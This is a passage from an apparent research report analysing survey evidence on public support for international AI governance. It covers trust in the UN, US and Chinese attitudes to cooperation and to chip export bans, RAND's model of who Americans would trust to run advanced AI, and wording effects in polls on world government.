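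Opinion of the UN had worsened in 10 of the 37 countries since Pew last asked, and improved only in Sri Lanka. The largest fall was in Nigeria, from 80% to 63% in a single year. Vision of Humanity's *Is public trust in the UN falling?* draws on Pew's figures and the Edelman Trust Barometer, another annual survey, and finds that trust eroded slowly over several decades and has recently declined more clearly.

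This decline doesn't necessarily mean that people are turning against cooperation. They could become more supportive of the idea while losing patience with the organisation that is supposed to arrange it. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 22,000 people in 31 countries in which support for international cooperation rose in 2026 after falling for several years. However, Global Nation campaigns for closer cooperation, and one of the three statements it used was about feeling more a citizen of the world than of one's own country, which is very different from backing a treaty.

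Trust also varies among international bodies. Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters* describes a Rockefeller Foundation poll of over 35,000 adults around the world. It found that 58% trusted the UN and 60% the World Health Organization, but no more than half trusted the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the International Criminal Court (ICC). The IMF attaches conditions to its loans, the WTO rules on disputes between states, and the ICC can try a country's leaders. People may have less trust in bodies that can impose something on their country, as an AI agency with inspectors would. Or they may just know less about these four bodies.

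### Wanting a regulator without trusting it

People want more AI regulation even in countries where many don't trust their own country to regulate it well. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports an Ipsos survey of 13,515 internet users in 16 economies, conducted from 21 February to 7 March 2025. In it, 82% agreed that their government "needs to do more to regulate AI". In Kenya and South Africa, the two African countries surveyed, 86% agreed, as did 80% in the United States and Canada together. Yet in Pew's survey that spring, 44% of Americans and 64% of Canadians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

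Agreeing with a statement is easy, so 82% is probably too high. But people can consistently want more from a government they think is doing badly. Zhang and Dafoe cite an earlier study in which people who distrusted others in general were more supportive of government regulation, even when they thought the government was corrupt. Later research they cite suggests that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust large companies.

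By that reasoning, Americans in 2018 had little cause to want the UN to regulate AI, since more of them had confidence in technology companies than in the UN. But in 2025, 74% of Americans in the University of Maryland survey backed a treaty on autonomous weapons that a UN agency would enforce. In another survey, in the spring of that year, only 57% had a favourable opinion of the UN. If both surveys represent the same public, at least 17% of Americans supported the treaty without viewing the UN favourably.

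The contrast is greater on the American right. In 2026, 35% of conservatives and 76% of liberals had a favourable view of the UN, but Republicans had supported the Maryland treaty almost as much as Democrats (75% and 77%). Conservatives and Republicans aren't identical groups, and the polls were taken at different times. Even so, many people who dislike the UN must have been willing to give it this task.

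They may have considered the UN's role a minor detail, or they may have preferred an inspector they disliked to none, since the survey didn't offer a treaty run by anyone else. Either way, their support could be fragile. An opponent could try to defeat such a treaty in the United States by campaigning against the UN and saying very little about weapons.

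## American and Chinese opinion on cooperating with each other

Most people in the United States and in China want the two countries to cooperate where they can, but each public trusts the other country's government least to govern AI. Most Americans also want to keep advanced AI chips out of China. These views are compatible and allow for talks on AI safety, but it would be hard to win Americans' support for an agreement to share technology.

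### Trust in the two governments

Li, a political scientist, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trust to govern AI (*Public trust toward global AI governance in geopolitical rivals*, 2025). Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Li presented these results at a talk in May 2025, so the surveys took place more than a year before the AI dialogue of September 2026.

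Other American surveys support China's place at the bottom of this ranking more clearly than the United States' place at the top. In Pew's 2025 survey, Americans trusted China least to regulate AI, but trusted the EU about as much as their own country. In a 2018 survey, they had more confidence in technology companies than in their federal government. The surveys used different questions and took place under different presidents, but Americans' trust in their own government on AI is evidently not very firm.

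If each public distrusts the other's government, a body that is neither public's first choice may be the easiest for both to accept. In an invented example, Americans rate their own government 6 out of 10, a research institute 5 and the Chinese government 2, while Chinese respondents rate their own government 9, the institute 6 and the American government 3. Each government gets 3 or less from the other country's public, but the institute gets at least 5 from both. This is consistent with the six-country experiment, in which people preferred agreements led by the UN.

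Li also found that people who see AI as good for society, and those who support international cooperation, trusted a wide range of actors more, including the rival. He suggests that stressing shared benefits and collaboration may help to narrow the gaps in trust. The surveys can't show that it would, because some people may simply be more trusting in general, or choose high numbers on every scale. Also, a message that raised trust in both governments equally would not narrow the gap between them.

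### How far to believe the Chinese answers

Chinese respondents may have overstated their trust in Beijing to avoid seeming disloyal. The same concern applies to the preference for national AI rules that Chinese respondents showed in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Respondents could also have overstated their distrust of the United States if they thought a hostile answer was safer while relations were bad.

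Americans are under no such pressure, yet they also ranked their own government first and the rival last. The order of the Chinese answers can therefore be explained without fear, although fear could still have widened the gap between the two governments. A list experiment, like the one in the climate surveys, could test whether it did.

Other surveys suggest that Chinese respondents do not all express the same view of the United States. *Threat and Opportunity* reports one that the Carter Center, an American non-profit, ran with Emory University. A Chinese survey company questioned 2,506 adults from its panel between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Asked how China should respond to American visa restrictions, 40% wanted to restrict Americans in return, 32% wanted to leave China's policy as it was, and 28% wanted to encourage more Americans to come.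 If respondents had all been giving the answer they thought officials wanted, they would probably have agreed more.

In the same survey, 73% agreed that the United States threatens China's national security and 14% disagreed. In a pilot survey of 1,428 people in July and August 2025, 61% had agreed. But 68% in the later survey thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, so at least 41% must have held both views.

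The survey's closest topic to AI was a common interest in innovation, but that could as easily mean joint research or an end to American chip controls as testing AI models for safety. We found no survey in which Chinese citizens were asked directly whether their government should work with the United States on AI safety.

Americans and Chinese people have similar views on relations between their countries in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 60% of Americans and 61% of Chinese people favour cooperating with the other country when possible and limiting its influence when necessary. They also feel about equally cool towards each other's countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, Chinese respondents to the Carter Center's survey gave the United States an average of 34, and Americans gave China 35 in October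 2025.

The Chicago Council and the Carter Center surveyed Chinese citizens together from 25 April to 16 June 2025. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that only 17% considered the United States a friend, but a majority wanted a mix of cooperation and containment.

### Americans are warming to cooperation

American support for cooperating with China rose sharply between 2024 and 2025. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports an online Ipsos survey of 2,148 adults, conducted from 18 to 30 July 2025, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 points. Asked to choose between "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China and actively working to limit the growth of its power, 53% chose cooperation, up from 40% a year earlier, and 44% chose limiting China's power.

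Support for cooperation rose most among Democrats, from 47% to 66%, and rose from 44% to 56% among independents. Only 33% of Republicans supported it, which made the gap between the parties the widest since the council first asked the question in 2006.

A year later, a growing number of Republicans also supported cooperation, Kafura (2026) reports in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*. Overall, 57% favoured cooperation and 40% favoured limiting China, while Republican support for cooperation had risen to 43%, according to 최 (2026) in *'중국 10년전보다 더 존중받아', 미국인 57% 대중관계개선 필요* ("China 'more respected than 10 years ago'; 57% of Americans see a need for better relations"), published by the Korean news site Newspim. The council interviewed 2,156 adults from 10 to 21 July 2026, according to Exame's Brazilian report *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo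 com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026). The poll therefore came two months before the AI dialogue.

It isn't clear why Americans changed their minds. 최 writes that the council could not tell whether they think better of China or are reacting against President Trump's policies, such as his tariffs. A reaction against Trump could explain the change among Democrats but is unlikely to explain it among Republicans. Republicans might instead have followed Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026, but then his most committed supporters should have been the most in favor of cooperation. Among Republicans who identify with his "MAGA" movement, however, 63% still wanted to limit China's influence and 36% wanted to cooperate.

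Warmer feelings also haven't turned China into a partner in most Americans' eyes. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026) shows how answers to one question changed:

| Americans think of China as | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| A competitor | 50% | 56% | 60% |
| An enemy | 42% | 33% | 28% |

The share of Americans who called China an enemy fell by 14 points, but the share who called it a partner rose by only 4. Republicans were still about three times as likely as Democrats to call it an enemy (44% compared with 14%), according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026).

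One survey seems to contradict this party gap. *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) reports that 59% of Americans wanted their government to work more closely with China's, including 65% of Democrats, 63% of Republicans and 39% of independents. The research centre NORC surveyed more than 2,000 adults in June 2025 for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans that promotes constructive relations with China.

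A month later, half as many Republicans favoured cooperation in the Chicago Council's survey. The wording can explain much of the difference. The committee asked about working together on "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries", which could include drug smuggling or a trade deal on American terms. A Republican could want that kind of cooperation and still choose limiting China's power when the Chicago Council offered it as the alternative. So the committee's result is weak evidence that Republicans would support an AI agreement with China.

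### Talking to China without selling it chips

Many Americans who want better relations with China would still deny it advanced technology. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 68% supported a ban on American companies selling sensitive high-tech products to China. In an Ipsos poll of 1,025 adults for NPR and the council on 13–15 March 2026, seven in ten wanted the ban, although 62% opposed significantly reducing trade (Montanaro, 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*).

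The most detailed survey on AI chips comes from American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for it from 1 to 5 May 2026. Voters read arguments for and against selling China AI chips and chose a side. They then read about a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the most advanced, along with arguments on both sides, and chose again:

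| | Prohibit any sale | Sell only less advanced chips | Sell the most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Democrats | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Independents | 55% | 35% | 10% |

Among Republicans, 67% would prohibit any sale. The 58% is more convincing than an answer to a single question, because these voters still chose a full ban after hearing about a compromise. But voters were told as fact that the United States was "far ahead" of China in AI chips, and the case for selling them was entirely about American companies and strategic advantage. It left out the argument that Washington could offer chips in return for Chinese limits on AI.

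A later poll had a similar result. YouGov Blue, a part of YouGov that works for progressive clients, polled Americans for the campaign group Demand Progress from 13 to 17 November 2026, and 64% would pause sales of advanced chips to China. The poll took place after the September dialogue, so the talks had not made most people willing to sell China the chips. We found no poll of Americans' views on the dialogue itself.

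The overlap between people who want good relations and people who want to withhold technology is considerable. The last column in this table is the smallest overlap that the two percentages allow:

| Survey | For closer or continued ties | For withholding technology | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council, July 2025 | 53% (friendly cooperation and engagement) | 68% (no sales of sensitive high-tech products) | 21% |
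| NPR, Chicago Council and Ipsos, March 2026 | 62% (no significant cut in trade) | About 70% (no sales of sensitive high-tech products) | About 32% |
| American Compass, May 2026 | 66% (a deal for more economic cooperation) | 58% (no sales of any AI chips) | 24% |

American Compass classed 39% of voters as "China Hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both chip exports and Chinese investment in the United States. Even among these voters, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation, while 24% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies.

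One explanation is that people judge each policy by what it would cost them. Talks cost almost nothing, but cutting trade with China raises prices in American shops, as the Chicago Council noted in its question on trade. A ban on chip sales mostly costs the companies that make the chips, and American Compass didn't mention any cost to ordinary people when it asked about one.

People may also think that chips are more dangerous than other goods. In the American Compass survey, 70% agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so that anything that helps one can help the other. Someone who believes this can be willing to buy Chinese furniture but still object to selling a Chinese company chips for training a powerful AI model.

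The reasons voters gave for restricting chip sales suggest that they care more about the dangers of AI than about winning a race. Among those who wanted a full ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. Another 18% chose the argument that China would steal the technology, and 17% chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Voters who fear what China might do with AI have a reason to want limits on Chinese AI as well as a ban on chip sales, which gives them more reason to accept limits on both countries than voters who mainly want the United States to win.

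*Americans want to outperform China not fight it* (2026), by the American centre-left think tank Third Way, explains support for talks in more competitive terms, saying that voters increasingly recognise the need to engage a rival to beat it. If so, that support is partly tactical and might not extend to an agreement that slowed American companies.

Governments can do both: during the Cold War, the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while restricting exports of advanced technology to it. But public support for cooperation and for export restrictions are related. As Democrats became more supportive of cooperating with China between 2024 and 2025, their support for the ban on high-tech sales fell from 78% to 56%. Gen Z, the youngest adults, are also more open than baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964) to both cooperation and chip sales. In the Chicago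 Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*, 59% of Gen Z and 48% of boomers favoured cooperation in 2025. In the American Compass survey, 39% of Gen Z and 69% of boomers wanted a full chip ban, though the Gen Z figure comes from only 122 people.

Americans might accept some chip sales to China if China gave something in return. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 66% supported lowering tariffs on Chinese goods if China reduced its trade imbalance with the United States. Among Republicans, 63% supported this, though two thirds otherwise wanted higher tariffs. We found no poll on a similar exchange for AI, in which China would get chips if it accepted inspections or limits.

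### Messages about an arms race

Politicians who want more cooperation, or less, will try to persuade the public, and Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included an early test of what they might say. All respondents read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A random quarter read nothing more. The others read one of three messages, which *Appendix B* to the survey report gives in full:

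- The nationalist message reported calls for the government to invest much more in AI research to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the American project to build the atomic bomb.
- The war message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control, with possible accidents involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
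- The common humanity message gave the same warning about accidents in the same words, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He called AI potentially the worst event in the history of civilisation, and said that good management could make it benefit the world.

Respondents then judged two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should make a serious effort to work with China against those dangers, even at the cost of some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between research laboratories and common safety standards.

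| Message | Agreed with more military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The messages barely changed support for cooperation. The widest gap between any two groups was 5 points, and with about 500 people in each group, a gap of less than about 6 points could plausibly be due to chance. The nationalist message was meant to increase support for military investment, but it didn't.

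The clearest change was in opposition to military investment, which was 14% among people who read no message and 20% among those who read the war message. That difference is larger than chance usually produces, but the experiment allows six such comparisons (three messages on two statements), and chance would produce at least one difference that large about one time in ten. The common humanity message is also evidence against a real effect, because it described the same dangers and opposition among its readers was 13%. The increase with the war message was therefore due either to Musk's mention of a world war or to chance.

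This experiment gives little support to Li's suggestion about shared benefits. Only the common humanity message mentioned AI's benefits for the world, and support for cooperation was just 2 points higher among people who read it than among those who read no message. However, even the group with no message had read about an arms race, and a campaign that repeated an argument for months might do more than a single paragraph. An effect of 2 or 3 points could also be real but too small for this survey to detect.

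The answers to the two statements were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 (*Appendix C*). A correlation of −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other to the same degree. If the answers were completely unrelated, about 24% of the people who read no message would have agreed with both statements. Many Americans apparently wanted both to compete and to cooperate with China in AI years before Washington restricted sales of AI chips to the country.

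They were less sure that cooperation would happen. Each respondent estimated the chance that the United States and China could cooperate on three of five issues. The table groups these estimates into those below 40% and those above 60%:

| Aim of cooperation | Chance below 40% | Chance above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 32% | 28% |
| Preventing AI cyberattacks | 37% | 25% |
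| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 37% | 23% |
| Supporting people who lose their jobs to automation | 44% | 19% |
| Preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 45% | 18% |

Respondents were most optimistic about cooperation on AI safety, but even on that subject pessimists slightly outnumbered optimists. Expectations may be higher now that the two governments have a standing dialogue on AI, or lower after years of trade disputes. No poll found for this report has repeated the question since the September dialogue.

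## National feeling, sovereignty and rivalry as predictors of individual views

Americans who worry about China leading the world in AI are more likely to want the US government to run the most advanced systems. Concern for American leadership is a weaker predictor of whether someone would prefer international management. Both findings come from a survey by RAND, a US research organisation, and a statistical model that does not account for party support.

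### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US adults through RAND's American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population on age, sex, race, education and income. RAND initiated the work itself and funded it from operating income and philanthropic gifts, according to its earlier report on the survey, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

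Respondents chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They picked one of seven answers, shown in random order: a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who named a type of organisation, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans prefer these partnerships, and they find this striking because the same people had rated American leadership in AI as very important.

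That conclusion is too strong because it sets aside the largest group, the respondents who chose "none of the above". If they were *N*% of the sample, the two partnerships together drew less than 2*N*%, because each drew less than *N*%. The partnerships also drew more than half of the remaining (100 − *N*)%, which is possible only if *N* is above 20. So at least about one person in five named no organisation. If the figure was 30%, the partnerships could have won more than half of the other answers with as little as 36% of the whole sample.

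The combined figure for the two partnerships is also a poor measure of support for international control, because a public-private partnership can consist of just the US government and a few American companies. "Multinational partnership" is vague too, since it could mean an agency of many governments or a joint venture between companies. The question was also about running AI systems, which is closer to operating a shared laboratory than to inspecting compliance with a treaty.

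Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. It could equally mean that people trusted none of the options, or would have preferred one that wasn't listed, such as a scientific organisation. The no-opinion reading has some support, because people who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose each of the other six answers over "none of the above", even a foreign government. That would be odd if "none of the above" mainly expressed distrust, but it makes sense if people who care little about AI tend not to have a view on who should run it.

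Question order probably didn't inflate support for partnerships. Respondents had already rated the importance of American leadership and their concern about Chinese leadership, and reminding people of the race with China should, if anything, push them towards their own government.

### What predicts choosing a multinational partnership

Sargent and colleagues then used a multinomial logit model to look for traits that go with each answer. The model uses several traits at once to predict which answer a person chooses. It works with odds, the number of people who choose one answer divided by the number who choose another. If 30 people choose the partnership and 20 choose "none of the above", the odds of the partnership over "none of the above" are 1.5.

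The model takes "none of the above" as its baseline and fits one equation for each of the other six answers:

ln(odds of the answer over "none of the above") = constant + *b*₁ × monitoring + *b*₂ × US leadership + *b*₃ × concern about China + terms for sex, generation and household income

The first three traits are ratings on scales that ran up to 10. They cover how important it is that someone monitors and oversees the most capable AI, how important it is that the United States leads the world in AI, and how concerned the person would be if China did. Raising a rating by one point, with everything else the same, multiplies the odds by exp(*b*), where *b* is the rating's coefficient. For concern about China, the coefficient for the US government is 0.135, so each extra point of concern multiplies the odds of choosing the government over "none of the above" by exp(0.135), or about 1.14.

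To compare two answers when neither is the baseline, we subtract one coefficient from the other. For concern about China, the coefficient for the multinational partnership is −0.046, so the difference between the partnership and the government is −0.046 − 0.135 = −0.181. Each extra point of concern multiplies the odds of choosing the partnership over the government by exp(−0.181), or about 0.83. Five extra points multiply them by exp(−0.905), or about 0.40. The last two columns of this table apply the same calculation to all three ratings:

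| Rating | Coefficient for multinational partnership | Coefficient for US government | Odds of partnership over government, one point higher | Odds, five points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring advanced AI | 0.208 | 0.111 | × 1.10 | × 1.62 |
| Importance of US leadership in AI | 0.162 | 0.231 | × 0.93 | × 0.71 |
| Concern about Chinese leadership in AI | −0.046 (not significant) | 0.135 | × 0.83 | × 0.40 |

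A figure of 0.40 means that if 100 people who rate their concern about China at 5 split evenly between the partnership and the government, about 29 of 100 similar people who rate it at 10 would choose the partnership and 71 the government. Both groups include only people who choose one of those two answers.

The published table tests each coefficient only against "none of the above", so it doesn't directly test this difference. One coefficient can be significant while another isn't, even if the two don't differ reliably from each other. A proper test requires knowing how the errors in the two estimates are related, which the table doesn't show, but a rough check is possible. The significance level of the government coefficient implies a standard error of at most about 0.052. If the error for the partnership is no larger, and the two errors are unrelated, the difference of −0.181 has a standard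 error of at most about 0.074. The difference is more than twice that size, so it is probably real.

People worried about China chose the partnership over "none of the above" about as often as anyone else, since the coefficient of −0.046 is close to zero. Concern about China was mainly associated with choosing the US government or private firms, which suggests that it increases support for American management more than it reduces support for international management.

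For American leadership, the difference between the two coefficients is −0.069, which is small and could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, it means that if the 100 people in the example differed by five points on the importance of American leadership instead, 41 or 42 would still choose the partnership. The model compares people who are equally concerned about China, so it separates the effect of wanting America to lead from the effect of fearing China. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.56, but plenty of people gave one a high score and the other a lower one.

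People who thought monitoring more important leaned towards the multinational partnership, although the monitoring question's examples of who might do it were the US government and a non-profit organisation. They were no more likely to choose a public-private partnership than "none of the above". This is the survey's best evidence that some Americans see an international body as the stricter supervisor.

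Sargent and colleagues conclude that demographic traits matter less than these attitudes, but household income is an exception. The odds of choosing the partnership over the US government were about 3.7 times as high for people in households earning $100,000 or more as for those in households earning under $25,000. By comparison, the model predicts that the odds differ by a factor of about 2 between people who give American leadership the lowest and highest possible ratings. The model doesn't include education, so the income difference may partly reflect differences in education. In the seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear difference between elites and other people on international rules, so richer people may not favour them everywhere.

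### Nationalism, isolationism, sovereignty and distrust of a rival

Someone might oppose an AI treaty for several reasons that all look like national feeling. Nationalism here means the belief that one's own nation is superior and should come out ahead of others. Isolationism is the wish for one's country to stay out of other countries' affairs. Attachment to sovereignty is the wish for a country's own institutions to make the decisions that bind it. A person with none of these attitudes may still oppose a treaty because they distrust one rival.

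These reasons lead to different views of specific proposals. A nationalist might welcome a global agency led by the United States because it could preserve an American advantage, but an isolationist would still object. Someone attached to sovereignty could support talks, shared research and a non-binding declaration, and object only to foreign inspectors. A person who distrusts China might accept those inspectors if they also inspected China, and might have no objection to a binding treaty with Canada and Britain.

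AI surveys have measured some of these attitudes much better than others:

| Attitude | What the person would object to | Closest measure in an AI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalism | Losing the country's lead | Importance of US leadership in AI (RAND, Pew) |
| Isolationism | Joining at all | Preference for developing AI alone (Gallup) |
| Attachment to sovereignty | Outsiders making binding decisions | Cooperating even if it reduces national sovereignty (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
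| Distrust of one rival | Relying on the rival to comply | Concern about Chinese leadership in AI (RAND), trust in the rival's government (Li, Pew) |

Distrust of a rival is the most clearly measured of these predictors. Li found that Americans and Chinese people each trusted the other's government least to govern AI. In RAND's analysis, people who were more familiar with AI were neither more nor less worried about China leading in it, after controlling for sex, education and age. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of competition with China.

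The importance people place on American leadership in AI is a poor measure of their nationalism. In the same survey, 72% rated it 6 or higher, and it is unlikely that all of them are nationalists. Ratings rose with familiarity with AI, and RAND suggests that many people want their country to lead so that it can seize the opportunities of a promising technology. A software engineer who expects good jobs from American AI could give the same score as someone who thinks America is the greatest nation. The six-country experiment compared nationalists with other people, but the account of it doesn't report whether nationalists favoured different terms.

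Lundgren and Tallberg's question combines two attitudes. An isolationist would disagree that the country should work with others to solve global problems, while someone who likes cooperation but values sovereignty would disagree because of the condition attached. On average, people who disagreed showed almost no preference between national and international AI rules. That average could combine isolationists who preferred national rules with others who didn't mind international ones as long as nobody enforced them. Asking about cooperation and sovereignty separately would show whether it does.

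Isolationism has the weakest evidence as a predictor. In Gallup's survey, 14% wanted the United States to develop AI alone, but this does not show that they opposed taking part in international rules for it. A person might expect partners to steal American research and still welcome a treaty that limited Chinese models.

The most detailed measures of foreign-policy attitudes come from a survey about support for military AI. Jungherr and colleagues asked about willingness to use force, confidence in the international order and trust in particular powers. Support for military AI was higher in Europe among people who distrusted Russia, and in the UK and the United States among people who trusted the United States. Attitudes to particular countries therefore predict opinions on some AI questions, in countries other than the two main rivals. But the survey was about military use, so it doesn't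 show whether these people would support a treaty. A Pole who wants better drones because of Russia may or may not want a treaty that limits Russia's drones.

### What a world government experiment shows about wording

Surveys of individual attitudes can make opposition look more fixed than it is. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) studied support for a world government, a far more drastic proposal than any AI agency. They surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021, through online survey companies, and randomly gave different groups different versions of the question. People's answers depended heavily on how the question described the proposal.

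One group judged a world government with no further details. Another read that it would be democratic, with people worldwide represented "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third read that it would have the right and the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth group read both descriptions. The answers ran from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option:

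| Proposed world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Either description raised support by nearly 20 points when countries counted equally, and adding the other made little further difference. Perhaps people who read only "world government" imagined a global dictatorship, and any reassurance was enough to dispel that fear. The description of global issues both limited the institution's powers and listed worthy aims, so the experiment can't show which of these persuaded people. If the limit did, people attached to sovereignty might more readily accept an AI agency whose powers covered only the largest models and left everything else to national law.

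The United States was the only country where no version won a majority. Americans rejected the version with no details by 70% to 30% and the fullest version by 55% to 45%, so even there the description raised support by about 15 points. About 31% of American respondents skipped the question, compared with 1% or fewer in every other country except the UK, where the polling company offered a "don't know" option. If Americans skipped every version at the same rate, roughly 31% of the whole US sample supported the fullest one, 38% opposed it and 31% didn't answer.

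Ghassim and Pauli suggest that Americans resist because their country is the leading superpower and could lose its privileged position. Across the 17 countries, support tended to be lower in countries that were more powerful, richer or freer. But power, wealth, freedom and population are related, and their effects are hard to separate with only 17 countries. China also fits the argument poorly. A majority there supported the fullest version, even though China scores higher than the United States on the analysis's index of national power, which gives a lot of weight to population.

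Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment nevertheless preferred national rules for AI. The surveys were six years apart, but together they show that people's general opinion of global authority may reveal little about how they want AI governed. The American evidence supports the same conclusion. Some Americans evidently dislike the phrase "world government" more than the thing itself, since Ghassim and Pauli cite other surveys in which most Americans backed a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global challenges. Such an organization would be close to a world government with limited powers, and much stronger than the agency for large-scale AI that 77% of Americans supported in the 2024 Maryland survey.

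### Could party leaders explain the same pattern?

People might also take their views on AI agreements from politicians they trust, which could make rivalry and national feeling look more important than they are. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that leaders in government and the media largely shape public opinion. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, reviews this research and reports that leaders' cues tend to work best on complex issues, with people who know little about them, and when a leader seems to share a person's beliefs. International control of AI is complex, and few people know much about it. The review also cites evidence that citizens often disagree with experts when politicians they favour do. This could weaken a campaign that relies on warnings from AI researchers.

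The RAND model leaves out party, which is a serious gap. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to see China as an enemy. When RAND ran its survey, a Republican was president, and Republicans were also more likely to trust the US to regulate AI. Republicans could therefore have been both more worried about China and more willing to choose the US government, even if the worry didn't affect the choice.

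An invented example shows how party could produce such an association. Suppose 700 of 1,000 Republicans and 400 of 1,000 Democrats are very worried about China, and everyone chooses between the partnership and the US government. Whether or not they are very worried, 60% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats choose the government. Overall, 540 of the 1,100 very worried people (49%) choose the government, compared with 360 of the other 900 (40%). The 9-point gap arises only because the very worried group has a higher proportion of Republicans. Adding party to the model of the real data would show how much of the actual association remains.

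Leaders of both parties have presented AI as a contest. Pew Research Center quotes Trump as saying that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and notes that Joe Biden also stressed keeping the technology from adversaries such as China. The White House plan that described a race for "global dominance" came out in July 2025, after the RAND survey, so it can't have produced the high ratings for American leadership, though earlier speeches could have contributed.

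In the same poll, more Republicans favoured stricter AI rules than opposed them, even at the risk of losing the lead to China. This suggests that voters don't simply follow their leaders, since Swartz lists Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks among those who have argued that regulation could hand China the lead. The Republicans who favoured stricter rules either hadn't heard the argument from these men or didn't accept it.

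Cues fit the evidence on international agreements somewhat better. Trump opposes global rules for AI, and the parties were far apart on coordination in Fox's poll. They were close together on the weapons treaty in the 2025 Maryland survey, where the briefing didn't mention the government's position. But the two questions also differed in form, so cues may not be the reason. The seven-country experiment found no clear left–right divide, as one would expect if most parties had not yet taken sides on who should regulate AI, but it measured ideology only by views on the economy.

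Messages about rivalry don't seem to be enough by themselves to change support for cooperation. The nationalist message in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, described in their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, barely changed it, but that message quoted a leaked memo, not a president. More relevant research by Ryan Brutger and Richard Clark, cited by Ghassim and Pauli, found that Americans' partisanship affects how they weigh leaders' messages about the cost of international organisations against the influence that the money buys.

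An experiment could directly test whether Republicans' views depend more on Trump's position or on distrust of China. Researchers would first ask participants about their party, concern about China and attachment to sovereignty. They would then describe the same AI agreement to everyone, telling one random group that Trump supports it, another that he opposes it, and a third nothing about his view. If Trump's position matters most, Republicans' support should differ greatly between the groups, even among those who worry about China. If distrust of China matters most, Republicans who fear Chinese cheating should oppose the agreement even when told that Trump supports it, unless it includes inspections.
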